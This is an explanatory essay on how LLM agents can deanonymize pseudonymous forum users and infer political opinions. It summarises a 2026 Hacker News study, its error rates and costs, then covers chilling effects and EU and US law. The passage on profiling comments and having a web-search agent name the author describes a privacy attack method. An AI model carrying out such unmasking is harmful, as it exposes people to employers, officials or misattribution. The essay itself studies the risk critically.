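
Many people write under a pseudonym, which makes it hard for an employer or border official to link a profile of their opinions to them. That protection is weakening. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the owners of accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

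The researchers chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they knew each user's real identity. A language model summarised each user's comments in a profile covering things like career, interests and location. They removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers, then gave the profile to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and made no guess for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

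These users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't try to unmask forum users who were really anonymous. They did run the agent on interviews with 33 scientists from a partly redacted public dataset, and believe it identified nine of them, though they had to check those matches by hand.

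Identifying anonymous users runs into the same problem as detecting rare beliefs. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 anonymous users have left enough traces for anyone to identify them. At the rates in the Hacker News test, the agent would correctly name 67 of those 100. If it also named the wrong person for 7.4% of all 1,000 users (25 out of 338), it would make 74 mistakes, and fewer than half of its identifications would be right. Someone could then be blamed for a stranger's opinions, which might also have been misread.

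An attacker can reduce such mistakes by accepting only the matches they are most confident in. In a separate test that matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles, the best method still correctly matched 45% of users when 99% of its matches had to be right. An older method that compared accounts statistically matched 0.1%.

In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a summary for general readers, Lermen recommends that platforms limit bulk downloads of users' posts. He also warns that small details can identify a person when combined. Thousands of people might share Ruth's job or her town, but very few would have the same job, town and bus route and also have a brother who drives a bus.

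### Writing less when watched

People may stop posting certain opinions if they expect an official to read them. The three unions suing the US government surveyed their members. In the car workers' union, which also represents many university staff, 217 of 257 non-citizens (84%) said they had changed their social media activity because of the alleged surveillance. So did 43 of 54 (80%) in the teachers' union. These percentages don't describe all foreign workers, because the unions ran the surveys for their own lawsuit and frightened people had more reason to reply. Only 1,655 of the teachers' union's 1.8 million members responded.

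Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed people a made-up Facebook post about US air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. Among those reminded, people who thought surveillance was justified became less willing to give their opinion when they believed they were in the minority. People who thought it unjustified didn't show the same pattern. The study measured what people said they would do rather than what they actually posted.

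Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) studied tweets from Saudi Arabia and found that prominent critics whom the government had imprisoned posted less criticism after their release, but their followers criticised the ruling family more.

Either reaction changes the evidence available for building profiles. If cautious people delete their posts and angry people write more, a model trained on earlier writing will be wrong about both groups. These changes add to the effect of ordinary social pressure, which already keeps people from posting some of their opinions.

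### The law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from processing data that reveals someone's political opinions or religious beliefs, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU Court of Justice has held that this covers inferences. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of a person's partner can count as revealing their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it ruled that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a company that wrongly labels someone left-wing can still break it.

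Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public". Ruth's stated support for the bus lane probably qualifies, but an inferred vote probably doesn't. In 2024 the Court ruled that a man's public remark about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, for personalised advertising. None of these cases involved a language model reading someone's comments, so applying them to Ruth extends the Court's reasoning.

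Austria's postal service used an algorithm to guess people's party sympathies from demographic details, and one man was upset to learn which party it had linked him to. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that he didn't have to prove serious harm to claim compensation under the GDPR, but that he did have to show some harm beyond the breach itself.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activity, which may include a neighbour profiling Ruth out of curiosity. Police follow a separate EU law that allows them to process data about people's beliefs when strictly necessary.

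The EU's AI Act also bans some systems that infer political opinions, but only from biometric data, such as a photograph of a face. The Act defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The meaning of Ruth's comments isn't such a characteristic, so the ban doesn't cover a model that infers her political opinions from them. A different ban in the Act could apply, because it forbids using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, whatever kind of data the profile uses.

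### The law in the United States

The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. The main limit on the government is the First Amendment, which protects speech. In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that two immigration provisions are unconstitutional when officials use them to revoke visas or deport people for protected speech. The ruling limits what officials may do about a post but doesn't forbid them to read it.

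Challenging the reading itself is harder. The Supreme Court ruled in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that people can't sue over surveillance merely because its existence makes them afraid to speak. The government relied partly on that ruling when it asked the court to dismiss the unions' case.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile background reports on job applicants to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the reports are accurate. Employers must also show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it. These rules may not help an applicant if the employer pastes her comments into a chatbot instead.

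The government wants to make more travellers list their social media accounts. In *The Government's Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements*, Morrow (2026) argues that the public has a right to know why the government changed its position on such rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to ban police forces that receive federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' posts. The ban would apply only to law enforcement, so it wouldn't stop an employer from profiling Ruth.
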